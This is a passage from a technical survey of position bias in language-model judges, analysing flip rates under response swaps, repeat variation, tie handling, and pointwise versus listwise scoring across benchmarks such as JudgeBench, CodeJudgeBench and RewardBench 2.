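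When flips are this rare, other scoring choices can decide the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.8 points in accuracy but trails in Cohen's kappa, at 0.841 against 0.875. If both labels are equally common and the judge always picks a winner, kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which would give Gemini about 0.93. Its reported kappa is probably lower because the accuracy figure leaves out pairs on which the judge didn't pick a winner, while kappa counts them. On that assumption, the reported scores imply that Gemini picked no winner on about 5% of pairs and Opus on about 2%. Opus would then have the higher accuracy over all pairs, at roughly 94% to Gemini's 92%.

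The choice of benchmark can hide more progress than any rule about response order. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 reached 66.7%, 75.1% and 81.2% accuracy on JudgeBench, but 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences.

Flips also persist among judges that aren't frontier models. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) ran every item in both orders, and a generative judge used as a baseline changed its verdict on 21.9% of them.

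### Code, where hard pairs remain

On a harder benchmark, judges can again flip their verdicts when the response order changes. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs built from programming-contest problems. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and between two test cases, each an input with its expected output, in 840. A program or repair counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem. Strong models wrote the candidates, so the errors are often subtle.

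Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, and a 14-point change means that the judge changed its verdict on at least 14% of pairs in that task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B were more accurate on all three tasks when the right answer came second. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the right program came first, but on repairs it was more accurate when the right one came second, so correcting for a position preference found on one task could increase the bias on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed least with the order and was also the highest on average, at 82.1%.

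The benchmark's main results are averages, and the bounds on C give a simple test of which gains would survive the strict rule. A judge with average accuracy a has a C of at most a, and a better judge with average accuracy b has a C of at least 2b − 1. The better judge is therefore certain to win under both rules if

1 − b < (1 − a) / 2

The strict rule counts a judge as correct only if it picks the better response in both orders. A lead in average accuracy is certain to survive this rule only if the leading judge makes fewer than half as many errors as the other. Claude 4 Sonnet just meets this condition against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an error rate of 20.1% against 40.9% (average accuracies of 79.9% and 59.1%), so its lead would hold however often either judge flips. Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B, with an average accuracy of 65.6%, beats specially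 trained judges as large as 70B, such as Self-Taught at 56.4%, but that lead could vanish or grow under the strict rule.

Some scores on the hardest pairs are well below 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, averaged 36.6% on the hard code-generation pairs. A slot preference can't cause this, since it cancels out in the average. Because C − W = 2a − 1, the share of pairs this judge gets wrong in both orders must be about 27 percentage points higher than the share it gets right in both. This is partly because Jiang and colleagues chose the hard pairs by how many top models judged them correctly, which selects pairs that mislead models. Still, swapping the order would not catch these errors. In the version published in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues report that variable names and misleading comments in the code also change the verdicts of every model they tested.

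One of their experiments comes close to applying both rules to the same judges. They had a model write five solutions to each problem and paired each correct solution with every incorrect one, alternating the correct solution's position. The judge succeeded only if it chose the correct solution every time. A judge that strongly prefers one position is likely to fail this test, because with two or more comparisons the correct solution has to win from both positions. On single pairs of programs, Nvidia's AceReason 14B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same average accuracy, 72.9% and 72.4%. In the harder test, AceReason scored 29.9% to Qwen3's 37.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, and 61.1% to 65.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

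Jiang and colleagues think AceReason's position bias is the likely cause, which is reasonable, but RM-R1 32B doesn't fit that explanation well. It favoured the second slot on every task, yet it scored ahead of Qwen3-14B on Gemini's solutions (39.4%) and far behind it on Claude's (51.0%). Errors that cluster on particular problems could also make two judges with equal averages score differently, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without C and W for each judge.

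## Separating order effects from random variation and ties

Many judges would change some of the verdicts that flip in a swap test even if they were given the same prompt again. A language model draws one token at a time from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. A swap test always involves a second run, so it picks up changes caused by chance as well as changes caused by order.

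Suppose a judge picks a given response with probability p when that response comes first and with probability q when it comes second. After a swap, its preference changes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Between two identical runs, averaged over the two orders, it changes with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (p − q)², so across a whole set of pairs

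flip rate = repeat instability + average of (p − q)²

The last term is the part that comes from order. In these three invented cases, the response in question is the better one.

| Judge | p | q | Flips after a swap | Changes on an identical run | Due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, ignores order | 0.7 | 0.7 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Noisy, leans to slot 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 36% |
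| Always picks slot 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first judge is right in both orders only 49% of the time, so it scores badly on consistent accuracy. But a majority vote over enough runs would nearly always find the better response. Voting over more runs in one order would make the second judge more reliably choose whichever response comes first, even when the other is better.

Distinguishing these judges requires at least two runs in each order. Four runs give two comparisons within the same order and four across orders, and subtracting the within-order disagreement rate from the across-order rate estimates the order effect. JudgeBench's 350 pairs would need 1,400 judgments instead of 700, though a random sample of the pairs would often be enough.

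### Stability, consistency and direction

Shi and colleagues designed their study with this problem in mind. They report three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of identical runs that give the most common verdict, averaged over prompts.
- Position consistency, when ties are not allowed, is 1 minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the flips, from −1 if every pair flips towards the first slot to 1 if every pair flips towards the second.

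The formula for preference fairness multiplies the second-slot flips (F₂) by their share of all flips (F), subtracts the same product for the first-slot flips (F₁), and rescales the result. The difference, F₂ · F₂/F − F₁ · F₁/F, simplifies to F₂ − F₁ because F₁ and F₂ add up to F. Rescaling with end points at −1 and 1 leaves this difference unchanged.

For MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues compared answers from 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and didn't allow ties. They set the temperature to 1 and ran a sample of the prompts three times each. Repetition stability is easy to misread, because a judge that tosses a coin would score 0.75 with three runs and two options. The rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree is more informative, and here it equals 2 × (1 − repetition stability).

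| Judge on MT-Bench | Repetition stability | Identical runs disagree | Flip rate | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.00 | about 0% | 33% | 0.07 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini keep the same verdict equally often when the responses are swapped. Nearly all of GPT-4o's flips come from the order, but o1-mini would change almost as many verdicts if given the same prompt again. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation, which holds for most of their judges but is doubtful for o1-mini. The comparison is rough because the repeats cover only three questions per task and four of the 30 models.

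The direction of the bias also depends on the task. GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second slot on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.02, but towards the first on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, with −0.13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench.

### Temperature zero does not remove the variation

The usual remedy for random variation is to fix the model version and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested how well this works. In a pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers that two smaller Gemini models gave to 80 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Each judge compared every pair of answers ten times in each order.

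Two identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 6.2% of prompts with the responses in one order and 7.6% in the other. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 2.86% and 2.89%. The disagreements were concentrated in a few prompts, where two runs disagreed about a third of the time or more. Ayyagari suspects the cause is the servers, which process many requests together and can round numbers slightly differently from one batch to the next, but did not test this.

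Ayyagari also argues that the pilot rules out position bias for this pair of models, because the repeat rates were similar in both orders and the same model won overall every time. The first reason is weak because a judge can be equally consistent in both orders and still give opposite verdicts. The second is better, but it rules out only an order effect large enough to change the overall winner, and one of the two models was clearly stronger. Ayyagari concedes that an effect could remain when the models are close. Comparing the runs across orders, prompt by prompt, would show whether order affected the verdicts without requiring new judgments.

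The full experiment used four judges and ten candidate models. The share of verdicts that changed on repetition ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall result for whether a model beat the baseline never changed, since random changes largely average out over hundreds of prompts. A preference for one position would not average out here, because the baseline's answer always came first, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could repeat almost every verdict and still favour the second answer throughout.

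*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) doesn't separate order effects from random variation. Two judges compared the responses for each of 29 tasks 50 times, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan describes these as repeated identical evaluations but randomized the response order between runs, so the 13.6% doesn't measure how often the judges would contradict themselves on an unchanged prompt.

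### Flips in opposite directions cancel out

Net position bias, the other common measure of order effects, changes little with random variation but can miss real order effects. It equals half the difference between the rates of first-slot and second-slot flips, so a judge with 20% of each has no net bias even though it flips on 40% of pairs. In terms of the probabilities above, net bias is half the average of p − q, so positive and negative values cancel. The order part of the flip rate is the average of (p − q)², whose terms are never negative and so can't cancel.

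A net bias of b thus means that the flip rate is at least 2b, but it sets no useful maximum. In their bias audit on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest of 21 judges. Its flips therefore went almost equally in both directions, but they could still have been common, and there is no flip rate for this judge. The table below gives the figures for six other judges. The repeat rates are estimates based on how often single runs matched the majority of runs.

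| Judge on MT-Bench | Net bias | Minimum flip rate it implies | Measured flip rate | Identical runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 3.8% | about 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 9.5% | about 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 4.0% | 18.1% | about 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 16.6% | 11.4% | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25.0% | 12.2% | about 1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38.4% | 18.9% | about 1% |

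In the last three rows, the measured flip rate is below the minimum, which is impossible if the judge always picks a winner and both figures describe the same runs. Six more judges have the same problem. Ties are a likely cause. Norman and colleagues define bias as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that the first response wins. If ties stay in the total, a judge that calls a tie 20% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly gets a bias of 0.10 without favouring either slot. Ties that stay the same after a swap would raise the bias score without adding any flips. The two figures also come from separate runs, so the bias scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3 8B need checking before anyone relies on them.

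Norman and colleagues use the term "consistency–bias paradox" for a judge with repeatability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10, and give Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as examples. Even if the bias scores are unreliable, the flip rates also support their point. Qwen 3 8B changes about 1% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt again and 19% when the responses are swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 changes about as many verdicts on an identical prompt as after a swap, so its few flips may be mostly random.

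They advise anyone with a highly repeatable judge to check that its net bias is below 0.10. That check would catch a judge that strongly prefers one slot, but not one whose preference varies from pair to pair. MiniMax M2.7 would easily pass, despite flipping on 18% of pairs.

### The slot next to the article

Zarei and colleagues measured flips, their direction and repeat variation in the same study. They took 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025 and had four open-weight models summarize each one. The longer summary initially won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. This share fell to 57% after the models revised the summaries to nearly equal lengths. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them.

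| Judge | Position of article | First-slot flips | Second-slot flips | Flip rate | Verdicts for slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
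| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is slot 1 when the article comes before the summaries and slot 2 when it comes after them. DeepSeek-V3.1 would seem to strongly prefer the first response in one layout and the second in the other. A label such as "prefers the first slot" therefore describes a judge together with its prompt. The last row is a real case of flips cancelling out, with a net bias of half a point despite a flip rate of almost 24%.

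Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. They found that flipped pairs were barely more similar in wording than the other pairs. This is weak evidence either way, because all the summaries were close paraphrases, and two nearly identical summaries can differ in quality if one gets a fact wrong.

They then ran the same prompt three times for each of 50 articles, with the article placed after the summaries. These repeated runs allow the subtraction described at the start of this section.

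| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Flip rate in the three runs | Flips beyond repeat variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% | 44 to 45 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% | 27 to 29 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% | 30 to 34 points |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% | 6 to 11 points |

More than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flips are of a kind that would also occur without swapping the responses. Its flip rate is about half that of GPT-4o-mini, but the part due to order is at most about a quarter as large. Zarei and colleagues requested a temperature of zero, but GPT-OSS-120b samples while it reasons, and GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting.

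### Better judgement or more abstention?

When Zarei and colleagues added the answer "Equal" to the same prompt, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight settings, although a tie option should help if judges fall back on position when they can't see a difference. The total includes ordinary flips and pairs that the judge called equal in only one order. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, flips fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs got a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. Under JudgeBench's rule, a judge would get a full point for those pairs in which the winner was the better response.

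When the prompt offered "Equal" as an answer, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose it, yet its flip rate in the layout with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The new wording had changed which summaries it chose. Across all judges and layouts, the wording changed 10% to 24% of the verdicts that named a winner both with and without the option. Swapping the summaries is therefore one of several prompt changes that affect verdicts when they should not.

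The tie option worked much better when combined with a step that Zarei and colleagues call reflection. The judge first writes a separate analysis of each summary, covering informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency, then uses these analyses to compare the two summaries on each criterion. The combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings.

Those percentages are measured against criterion-by-criterion judging with neither aid, where disagreement ranged from 33% to 82%, rather than against the flip rates of 24% to 53% for overall choices. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were inconsistent on 28.0% of pairs when it only had to name the better summary, and on 36.0% of comparisons under the full method. In the other settings, the full method produced less disagreement than the simple one, though giving an overall verdict and giving four separate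 ones are not quite the same task.

Most of the drop in disagreement depends on letting the judge answer "Equal". Averaged over the eight settings, disagreement fell by 27 points with both reflection and the tie option, but by only 6 points with reflection alone, which increased disagreement in three settings. The share of comparisons in which the same summary won in both orders, which Zarei and colleagues call coverage, also fell, from an average of 51% to 19%.

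Abstaining can still show good judgement if the judge abstains on the right pairs. If it called ties at random, flips and consistent winners would fall by the same proportion. The table compares reflection with and without the tie option, for prompts that put the article after the summaries.

| Judge | Same winner twice, no ties | Same winner twice, ties allowed | Flips, no ties | Flips, ties allowed | "Equal" twice |
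|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 8.9% | 63.2% | 9.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.5% | 13.2% | 34.5% | 7.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60.8% | 23.6% | 39.2% | 2.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 29.2% | 30.9% | 2.2% | 57.8% |

Allowing ties removed 94% of GPT-OSS-120b's flips and 61% of its consistent winners, so the model was more likely to declare a tie where its choices had been unstable. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well. For GPT-5-mini, ties removed 77% of flips and 80% of consistent winners, which is no better than declaring ties at random. When GPT-4o-mini still picked a winner in both orders, it chose the same position twice in about half of cases, the rate expected from random choice.

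The study has no human labels, so the lost winners may have been correct verdicts or arbitrary ones that happened to survive the swap. Many of the ties are probably reasonable, since the judges mostly gave them for fluency and coherence, where modern models write equally well. Informativeness is harder to judge because the judge has to compare which facts each summary keeps. With both aids, median disagreement was 4.0% on fluency but 42.7% on informativeness, so the pooled figures overstate how well the method worked on the harder criterion.

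### Estimating each judge's bias

Allowing ties is useful despite the lost coverage, because forced choices can't show how many pairs are really equal, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge*. A judge that picks response A 60% of the time when forced to choose might rate no pairs as tied if it could, or it might rate half of them as tied and favour A in 30% of all pairs and B in 20%. Both possibilities produce the same data when the tie option is removed.

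They also prove that a single order can't separate a preference for a response from a preference for its slot. In their model, θ stands for how strongly the judge favours A over B because of its content, and β for how strongly it favours the first slot. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second

If the judge sees the responses in only one order, we know only the sum of the quality and order effects, so a good response in a bad slot looks the same as a mediocre one in a good slot. When the judge sees both orders, the difference between the two lines is 4β, regardless of the quality of the responses.

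Zhang and colleagues applied the model to SummEval, a set of news summaries with ratings from experts and crowdworkers, and ran three judges at temperature zero. A negative β means the judge prefers the second slot. For two equally good summaries, β also implies how often the judge picks the second one when it names a winner.

| Judge | Estimated β | Second slot wins between equals | First-slot flips | Second-slot flips |
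|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | about 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | about 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | about 99% | 1 | 794 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's main experiment, where the candidate's answer always came second. If it favoured the second answer there too, every candidate had an advantage over the baseline. It is far from certain that it did, because Norman and colleagues found a net bias of only 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3% for this model on MT-Bench.

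The source text comes before both summaries in the BayesJudge prompt, so the first slot is next to it, but all three judges leaned towards the second. GPT-4o-mini did the same in the matching layout in Zarei and colleagues' study, where it was the one exception to a preference for the slot next to the article. That preference may therefore be common among the judges they tested without being a general rule.

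BayesJudge gives each judge a single β for all pairs, which makes the estimate easy to use as a correction. But a judge that favors the first response on some pairs and the second on others could get a β close to zero. Its changes of verdict when the order is swapped would then look like uncertainty about close pairs. Running each order several times would separate order effects from uncertainty, because a judge that is only uncertain also changes its verdict when the order stays the same.

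## Judges that score one response, or choose among several

A pointwise judge can't flip, but it can give two responses the same score. A benchmark then needs a rule for scoring ties, and that rule affects the results as much as the treatment of flips does.

### J1 as a pointwise judge

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise versions of J1 on the same 22,000 pairs they used for the pairwise versions. They prompt the judge to work out what an ideal answer would look like, compare the response with it, and give a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. During training, the judge scores the two responses of a pair separately and gets a reward of 1 if the better one scores higher, but no reward for a tie.

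They also count ties as failures, and conclude that the pointwise judge does better on consistent accuracy. The table below adds the score each judge would get if ties and pairs judged correctly in only one order earned half a point. W is the remainder, so it includes any unusable outputs.

| Judge | Benchmark | C | Tied, or right in one order only | W | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
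| 8B pairwise | PPE Correctness | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| 8B pointwise | PPE Correctness | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise | PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 22.8% | 16.0% | 72.6% |
| 70B pointwise | PPE Correctness | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
| 8B pairwise | JudgeBench | 42.0% | 30.5% | 27.5% | 57.3% |
| 8B pointwise | JudgeBench | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% |
| 70B pairwise | JudgeBench | 60.0% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 70.8% |
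| 70B pointwise | JudgeBench | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 68.3% |

On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge leads the 8B pairwise judge by 14.7 points under the strict rule and trails it by 0.3 with half credit. The two are about equally good at telling right responses from wrong ones, but they behave differently when they can't tell which response is right. The pairwise judge usually contradicts itself after the responses are swapped, while the pointwise judge usually scores one response higher anyway and is often wrong. When the pointwise judge picks a winner, it is right 59% of the time, compared with 65% for the pairwise judge when its verdict stays the same after the swap. The 70B judges show the same pattern with smaller gaps.

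JudgeBench gives a different result at 8B, where the pointwise judge leads under both rules. Its 4.4-point lead with half credit is just over one standard error on 350 pairs, so it could be luck. At 70B the two judges tie on C, and the pairwise judge leads by 2.5 points with half credit.

In all four comparisons, the pointwise judge has the higher W. Scoring responses separately guarantees that the same response wins in both orders, but it doesn't make that response more likely to be the right one. The pointwise judge's errors are also harder to find, because swapping the order of the responses doesn't reveal them.

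How much the missing warning matters depends on what else can expose the judge's errors. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pairwise judge gets 39.4 of every 100 pairs right in only one order. If a person checks those pairs, 78.5 of the 100 end up right. With the pointwise judge, the same number of checks would cover the 9.4 ties and 30 other pairs picked at random, and about 75 would end up right. Checking the pairs with the closest scores would probably do better than picking at random, so the size of the score gap may make up for much of the missing warning.

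### What training and averaging do to ties

Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for the small J1, can also act as a pointwise judge without further training. On PPE Correctness it has a C of 42.9% and ties on 25.1% of pairs. J1's training raised C by 10.9 points, but it also raised W from 32.0% to 36.8%, so the score with half credit for ties rose by only 3 points. On JudgeBench, C rose by 11.4 points and the half-credit score by 2.

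The reward probably explains this, as it did for the pairwise judge with the consistency reward. Equal scores earn nothing, while breaking the tie on an irrelevant feature earns 1 about half the time, so training discourages ties even where a tie is the right answer.

Whitehouse and colleagues reduced ties in another way, by sampling 32 scores for each response and averaging them. Accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 53.8% to 60.7% for the 8B judge and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the 70B judge. Breaking the original ties at random would have given 58.5% and 71.9%, so averaging also picked up small differences that a single score missed, or removed some of the noise in the scores.

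The effect was larger on the human-preference part of PPE. The 70B judge got 50.6% with one score per response, which looks like guessing, and 65.1% with 32 scores. Much of the difference must have come from ties, or from near-ties that a little noise could decide either way.

With 32 samples each, the 70B pointwise judge also scores slightly higher than the pairwise one on PPE Correctness, 74.8% to 73.7%. That lead is uncertain for another reason. The pointwise judge's published scores on the benchmark's five parts average 77.8%, not 74.8%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

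### Choosing the best of four

When there are many responses, scoring each one separately takes fewer runs than comparing them in pairs. Ten responses need ten runs, compared with the 90 that JETTS uses to compare every pair in both orders. A judge can also read all the responses in a single prompt and pick the best, which takes one run but makes order matter again.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several valid answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In the first five areas, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. This lower baseline leaves more room between guessing and good judging, and models score about 20 points lower than on the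 original RewardBench.

The sixth area, Ties, works differently. A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven right answers. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

A reward model simply scores each response. For prompted judges, Malik and colleagues tried two settings:

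- **Ranking.** The judge reads all four responses in one prompt and picks the best.
- **Rating.** The judge rates each response separately from 1 to 10. If the correct response shares the top rating with one, two or three others, the judge gets 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 of a point.

The code released by Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, uses the ranking prompt by default. But it always uses ratings for the Ties area, because some prompts there have more than 20 responses.

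The fractions extend half credit to four responses. A judge that rates everything 7 scores 25%, the same as a guesser, and any tie gets the average score of breaking it at random. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several responses the same rating. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* data, which cover 188 judges and reward models, only about 2% of the item scores are fractions. That understates how often rating judges tie, because the data include reward models, whose finely graded scores rarely tie, and because a tie for the top rating between wrong responses scores zero rather than a fraction.

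Malik and colleagues tested prompted judges in two settings, scoring one response at a time and choosing among several, and reported each judge's better score. Their table of top models marks which entries are prompted judges but not which setting each one used, so readers can't tell which scores response order could have affected. Reporting the higher of two scores also gives prompted judges a small advantage over reward models, which get only one. If both settings were equally good and their errors were unrelated, this would add about half a point on average. That can change a ranking, since Claude Opus 4 and the reward model INF-ORM both score 76.5%.

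### Order effects with four responses

Malik and colleagues don't say whether they shuffle the four responses in the ranking prompt. If the correct response were always in the same position, a judge's score would partly measure its preference for that position, as it would on the original RewardBench without shuffling.

A full test of order would take 24 runs per item, one for each arrangement of the four responses. Four runs can put every response in every slot once if the first response moves to the end each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. With four runs, the strict rule is much harder to satisfy by luck.

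| How the judge guesses | Average accuracy over four rotations | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random each time | 25% | 0.4% |
| Always picks slot 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Picks a response at random and sticks with it | 25% | 25% |

An average also hides more than it does with pairs. If a judge isn't right in all four rotations on an item, it can still be right in three. Average accuracy a is therefore at most C + ¾(1 − C), where C is now the share of items that it gets right every time. This gives

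C ≥ 4a − 3

A judge that averages 90% accuracy across both orders of each pair is right in both orders on at least 80% of the pairs. With sets of four responses, each shown in four orders, a judge with the same average could be right in every order on as few as 60% of the sets.

The construction of the factuality items hints at how unstable such choices can be. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses as accurate or inaccurate. They then showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet the four responses for each prompt, asked which was the most accurate, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore picked the response labelled accurate on every remaining item, yet it scores only 73.3% on the finished set. The benchmark's prompt, which is more general than the one used in the check, could have contributed to the drop, as could a different response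 order, separate ratings or random variation.

### Combining several orders

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* tests whether judging responses in several orders improves the choice. Its method, PCFJudge, gives the judge the same four responses in seven orders. Each time, the judge scores every response from 0 to 100 and notes factual errors, unsupported details and suitable caution. A response's average score makes up half of its final score. The rest is based on its rank, how often it came first and, for 5% of the total, its caution.

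The test used 300 of RewardBench 2's factuality items. The headline result for GPT-5.4 is a rise from 86.0% to 91.3%, but it compares one run per item with 21, because the developers ran the set of seven orders three times and averaged the results. They also ran useful controls:

| Judge | One run, original order | Original order seven times | Seven different orders | Seven different orders, three times |
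|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 89.7% |

Repeating the original order made almost no difference, so the gain from seven orders doesn't come only from more runs. For GPT-5.4 that gain is 3.3 points, or ten items. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven orders beat seven repeats by only four items, which could easily be chance. The main result is statistically clear for GPT-5.4, which got 21 items right that it had missed before and missed 5 that it had gotten right. The evidence is weaker for Claude, where the counts were 17 and 7.

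The study doesn't report where the correct response sits in the original order. If it is always in the same slot, the 86% includes any advantage or disadvantage of that slot, and part of the gain could come from moving the correct response to a slot the judge picks more often. Seven orders also can't put each of four responses in every slot equally often, though four or eight could.

Fewer runs may be enough in practice. With three orders, GPT-5.4 reached 89.3% and Claude reached 87.0%. The weights in the final score hardly mattered. With seven orders, counting how often the judge ranked each response first gave 89.0% for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% for Claude.

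### The order of the options on a rating scale

Pointwise judging removes the order of the responses, but many prompts still list a description of each score, from 1 to 5, and have the judge pick the one that fits best. That makes scoring a multiple-choice question, and an option's position can affect how often the judge picks it.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured this with six open-weight judges on four datasets. Each score kept its description, but they listed the five options in ten different orders, so that every score appeared in every position twice. A judge that ignored position would then pick each position 20% of the time. These are some of the results for the news summaries in SummEval:

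| Judge | Picks the first option | Picks the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the position preference depends on the judge, as it does with pairs. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale weakened the preference by about a third.

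A swap test can't detect this kind of order effect. If the options stay in the same order for every response, the judge scores both responses on the same biased scale, and the comparison comes out the same whichever response it reads first. The bias may cancel out when it shifts both responses equally, but it can also give two different responses the same score, or change one response's score but not the other's.

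Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested whether varying the order makes scores more accurate. Each judge scored every item ten times under each of three conditions: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, or the usual order from 1 to 5 every time. The researchers then measured how well the average scores correlated with human ratings on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of human-written stories. Across the 12 combinations of six judges and two datasets, the balanced orders clearly beat the fixed order in eight and never clearly lost. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, where the correlation rose by 0.083. Balanced and random orders were almost equally good, with no clear difference in ten of the 12.

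As with PCFJudge, most of the benefit came from the first few orders. Three orders gave 70% of the gain from ten orders, and five gave 87%. Ten runs in the fixed order gave 8%. Those runs were nearly identical because the judges ran at temperature zero.

Some of the gain may come from finer scores rather than from removing bias. On a five-point scale, ten near-identical runs average close to a whole number, whereas runs with ten different orders can average 3.7, for example. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues raised the temperature of Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation with human ratings on HANNA rose from 0.22 to 0.31, even though its position preference stayed the same.

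The same caution applies to their most striking result. When a judge ranked four responses to the same prompt, switching from the fixed order to the balanced orders changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Broken ties could account for some of the changes they attribute to rubric order. Four responses with whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often tie for first place, and the finer averages from the balanced orders will break many of those ties. GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, still changed its top response on 21% to 38% of prompts. The result does show that a single score on a five-point scale is a poor way to pick the best of several close responses.

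### The order of the criteria

Some prompts ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues varied the order of these criteria too. Position affected the average score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was usually between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The largest gap was 0.8, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval.

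A gap that size could easily determine which of two models scores higher if their scores came from prompts with different layouts. If the prompts share a layout, the effect applies to both models and may largely cancel out. Varying the order of the criteria improved agreement with human ratings in six of 12 comparisons, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

### Reversing the scale

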